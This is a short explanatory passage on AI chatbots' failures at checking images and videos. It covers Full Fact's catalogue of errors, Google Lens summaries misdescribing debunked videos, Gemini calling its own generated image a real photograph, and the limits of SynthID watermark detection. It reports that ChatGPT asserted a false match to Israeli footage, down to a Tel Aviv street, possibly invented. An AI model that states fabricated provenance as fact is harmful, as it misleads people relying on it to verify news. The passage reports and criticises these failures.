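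Full Fact's list of chatbot errors seems to include examples of each kind of failure. The errors about the Ryanair picture were probably due to missing evidence, since all three models corrected themselves when the fact-check appeared. In the Glasgow fire case, by contrast, ChatGPT said that a video of the fire matched footage posted by an Israeli outlet in October 2024, and even named a street in Tel Aviv. Only a record of its searches would show whether it misread a real page or invented the match.

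The tools can also get a video wrong after a fact-check has been published. In 2025, Full Fact used Google Lens to search for screenshots from misleading videos it had already checked, and the AI summaries gave false accounts of some of the videos.

In *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes*, Novak (2026) describes asking Google's Gemini in October about an image of Donald Trump and the Texas politician Ken Paxton with Grimace, a McDonald's mascot. Gemini had generated the whole image, but misidentified it as a real photograph of the two men with Grimace added.

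Google's new site, SynthID.com, checks more directly by looking for an invisible watermark in the file. But it detects only images made with tools from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, so a picture with no watermark could still have come from another company's generator.
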